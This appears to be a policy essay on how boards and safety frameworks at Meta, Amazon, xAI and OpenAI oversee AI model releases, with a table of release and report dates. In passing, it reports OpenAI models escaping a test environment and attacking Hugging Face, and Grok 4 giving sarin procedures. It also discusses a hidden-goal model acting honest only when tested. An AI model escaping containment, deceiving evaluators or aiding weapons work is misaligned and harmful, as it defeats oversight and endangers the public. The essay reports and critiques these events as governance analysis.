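A controlling owner can also limit a board's independence. Epstein (2026) argues in *Public Company, Private Control* that the stronger a founder's control, the more a board needs to show independence in practice. He is right about the need, but it is hard to see how SpaceX's directors could meet it when Musk can replace them. A board's formal power can fail even without a controlling shareholder. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

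Meta's privacy programme suggests a way to partly protect board oversight from a controlling shareholder. Under an order from the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, members of the board's audit & privacy committee must meet special independence requirements, and only Meta's independent nominating committee can recommend adding or removing them. The audit & privacy committee oversees the choice of an outside assessor, who examines the programme every two years. Zuckerberg controls the shareholder vote, but he could not abolish these arrangements without putting Meta in breach of the order. Meta describes no equivalent for the release of AI models. The terms recorded by Delaware's attorney general give OpenAI's safety committee somewhat similar protection.

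Amazon could probably gain most from acting on its own. It has no shares with extra votes, and its board could require that a committee see the test results before the company releases any model that exceeds a threshold. At Meta and xAI, a safety committee without outside legal backing would be closer to an adviser. It would still be useful, because an owner who overruled its written objection could not later claim ignorance of the danger.

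## What actual releases and outside assessments show

Meta published a safety report for its Muse Spark 1.1 model on launch day, while Amazon and xAI have each published one for a model that customers were already using. In announcing its open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, Meta did not say who approved the release. OpenAI is the only one of these companies with a board committee that can halt a release. The committee did not halt Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity.

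| Company | Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | Same day |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open (open weights) | 15 October 2026 | Model card same day, full report promised "soon" |
| Amazon | Nova 2.0 Lite | Before the report | January 2026 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |

### Meta

In its framework, Meta promises to describe the internal process that led to a recommendation to deploy a model. The summary of the Muse Spark 1.1 report explains the reasoning. The model was rated high-risk before safeguards because Meta could not rule out dangerous abilities in chemical and biological weapons or in cybersecurity. Meta judged its safeguards sufficient and concluded, "we therefore release Muse Spark 1.1".

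That sentence identifies neither of the executives who decide under the framework. The report lists the preparedness and alignment team of Meta Superintelligence Labs, Alexandr Wang's division, among its authors, so at least some of the people who judged the safeguards good enough work for the executive who approves releases.

The report was timely, as it has the same date as Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*. Meta was also prompt with the first Muse Spark model. However, on 8 April 2026 it presented its rewritten framework together with the first safety report under it, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, so outsiders had no chance to comment on the rules beforehand. That report found the residual risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's own assistant. The finding would not automatically apply to a model whose weights anyone can download.

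PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies Muse Spark Open as an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2 and describes tools for training it further. Attackers could use the same tools to remove its safeguards. Meta writes in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model additional safety training because of the risks of open weights, and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. Meta put detailed results in the model card but had not yet published the full evaluation report when it released the weights.

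In the announcement, Meta calls its framework the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a different title from the one it used in April. It does not say whether anything else changed, or whether the two executives still decide.

Meta seems to decide whether to publish a model's weights separately from its decision to launch the model. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights. Version 1.2 presumably came out before then, so at least six weeks passed between its launch and the publication of its weights. Directors could have reviewed the open-weight release in that time without delaying the original launch, which weakens the objection that boards meet too rarely to check releases.

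Meta has also held back the weights of its stronger model, Muse Wonder, and Wang gave security and performance as reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). This is weak evidence that an executive can be cautious without a board's prompting, since keeping the best model proprietary also makes commercial sense.

### Amazon

Amazon's framework has thresholds in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and automated AI research and development. In July 2025 Amazon reported that it had tested Nova Premier in all three areas and found it safe to release. That conclusion suggests the model stayed below every threshold, in which case the framework did not require any senior executive to approve the release.

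Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), of Amazon's Nova responsible AI group, evaluated Nova 2.0 Lite in the same three areas and described it as already generally available. Amazon may well have finished the tests before the launch, but customers could not read this evaluation until afterwards. The evaluation covers one of the four models in Amazon's technical report on the Nova 2 family, although that model is among the most capable.

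A late evaluation would matter more for Ergo, because Amazon cannot take back the model's weights, which it released on 1 December 2026. Amazon posted them with a licence and a model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

The benchmarks reported by Amazon (2026) cover coding, science and office work. They don't measure the three dangers in the framework, but they suggest that cyber risk is a serious question. Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, against 71.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 56.6% for Muse Spark Open. On Amazon's private coding tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3% and Ergo 65.4%. Writing software and breaking into it are different skills, but they overlap enough that an evaluation against the cyber threshold matters more for Ergo than for a weaker coding model.

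### xAI

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with "no meaningful safety guardrails", according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the company's August 2025 framework. xAI published the model card together with that framework, when customers had already been using the model for weeks. It acknowledged that Grok 4 had strong abilities in biology and chemistry, so safety depended on the safeguards.

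In the card, xAI reported that Grok 4 answered no more than about 1% of harmful queries, even when testers tried to defeat its safeguards. About a week later, the model still complied with a plain request for detailed procedures to make the nerve agent sarin, though it later stopped doing so. AI Lab Watch could not explain the mismatch and suggested that xAI's test questions might have been unrealistic. One successful request does not disprove a 1% rate, but a request for sarin procedures is among the most obvious that a chemical weapons filter should catch.

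xAI also changed the card without announcing it. The original said that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Grok 4. The institute had found that a version without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, as other leading models did. Within two days xAI removed all mention of the institute but left the card's date unchanged. It kept the reassuring claim that "third-party testing" had found the model's hacking abilities to be below a professional's. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a disagreement about whether xAI could name the institute, but readers lost the means to check the claim.

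xAI tested its next model earlier. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, the company writes that it evaluated the model before release, using a "near-final" version. That is a real improvement on Grok 4, although a company can still change a model between a near-final version and the one it ships.

AI Lab Watch objected mainly to the rule in xAI's 2025 framework that a model must lie less than half the time on the MASK test. It argued that a model with hidden goals could behave honestly whenever it suspected a test, so a good score would be little evidence about the risk of losing control of it. The limit was also looser than it sounded, because evasive answers do not count as lies. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%. The critique also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who complained that xAI listed no procedure, veto points or rules for deciding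 on a release.

xAI's June 2026 framework drops the poor measure but does not replace it with a better one. xAI still does not say who could veto a release, so Mowshowitz's complaint largely stands.

### OpenAI and its committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had a clear chance to use its powers when the company released Astra in September 2026, but it evidently did not halt the release. The committee may have examined the evidence closely and won extra safeguards beforehand, or it may have left the matter to management, as the company's framework allows. A known disagreement between the committee and management would be a much better test of whether the committee changes outcomes.

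The committee also depends on the staff who prepare the evidence, and OpenAI reorganised them that summer. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not disbanded the team (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*, update to the original story), but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

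The two accounts differ less than the headlines did. Both say that senior staff in separate groups handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI added that they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. This resembles the system of risk owners that Campos and colleagues recommend. Constantin worries that no single team now has the whole picture. If so, directors on the committee would have to combine the separate assessments themselves or rely on Jain to do it.

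In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, appealed directly to the committee in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they also addressed to the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to let staff work openly with outside experts, and to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor. Researchers currently look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, a method that the three warned is becoming less reliable.

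The letter also describes a way for directors to learn about risks other than through formal reports. Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable and, according to the letter, had discussed this work with board members and senior executives. If the dismissals frighten other researchers, as the three believe they will, directors may hear less from the people who notice problems first.

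OpenAI, rather than the committee, replied publicly on 9 October that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers maintain that they followed the company's norms at the time, and outsiders cannot settle the dispute from these statements. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly promised outside assessors such access on 12 September, before the dismissals, so the announcement is not good evidence that the letter or the committee changed anything.

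### A pledge to create board committees

Other companies have now promised something like OpenAI's committee. On 29 September 2026, six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models are to have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The committee would receive reports from all the others and make sure the company deals with any problems, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The magazine lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as taking part in the meeting, but not Amazon.

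For Meta and xAI, this would be a substantial change. Directors would gain the power to be informed and probably to review, though it is unclear whether making sure that a company deals with problems includes stopping a release. The accord has no legal force for now, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". At xAI, the independence of any such committee would also be doubtful, because Elon Musk can replace the directors on it.

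Meta released Muse Spark Open sixteen days after the meeting, and its announcement does not mention a board committee. That was very little time to set one up, so the omission is weak evidence about whether Meta will keep the promise. But the company did not wait for a committee before making a release it cannot undo.

### What outside ratings measure

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The comparison is useful for finding gaps, and the low scores suggest that even the better frameworks fall well short of ordinary practice in older industries. But the scores apply to documents, so a company can improve its score by rewriting its framework without changing how it decides on releases.

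The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, measures disclosure. Its *Amazon Transparency Report* gives Amazon a point for stating how it acquires training data, including by licensing data and crawling the web. The point is for disclosing these methods, whether or not readers approve of them.

Ratings of safety or governance are easier to misread because they appear to measure conduct, even when they rely on what companies publish, as the Future of Life Institute's index does in part. An assessor who relied on Grok 4's model card would have credited xAI with safeguards that stopped about 99% of harmful queries, while AI Lab Watch found a serious failure by typing in one question. Conversely, a company with a careful but unpublished review process would score badly.

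Board oversight is particularly hard to grade from documents. Meta or xAI could earn credit for writing a safety committee into its framework before the committee had met. If a company published the date its committee reviewed a model and any objections the directors raised, assessors could at least check whether the review came before the launch.
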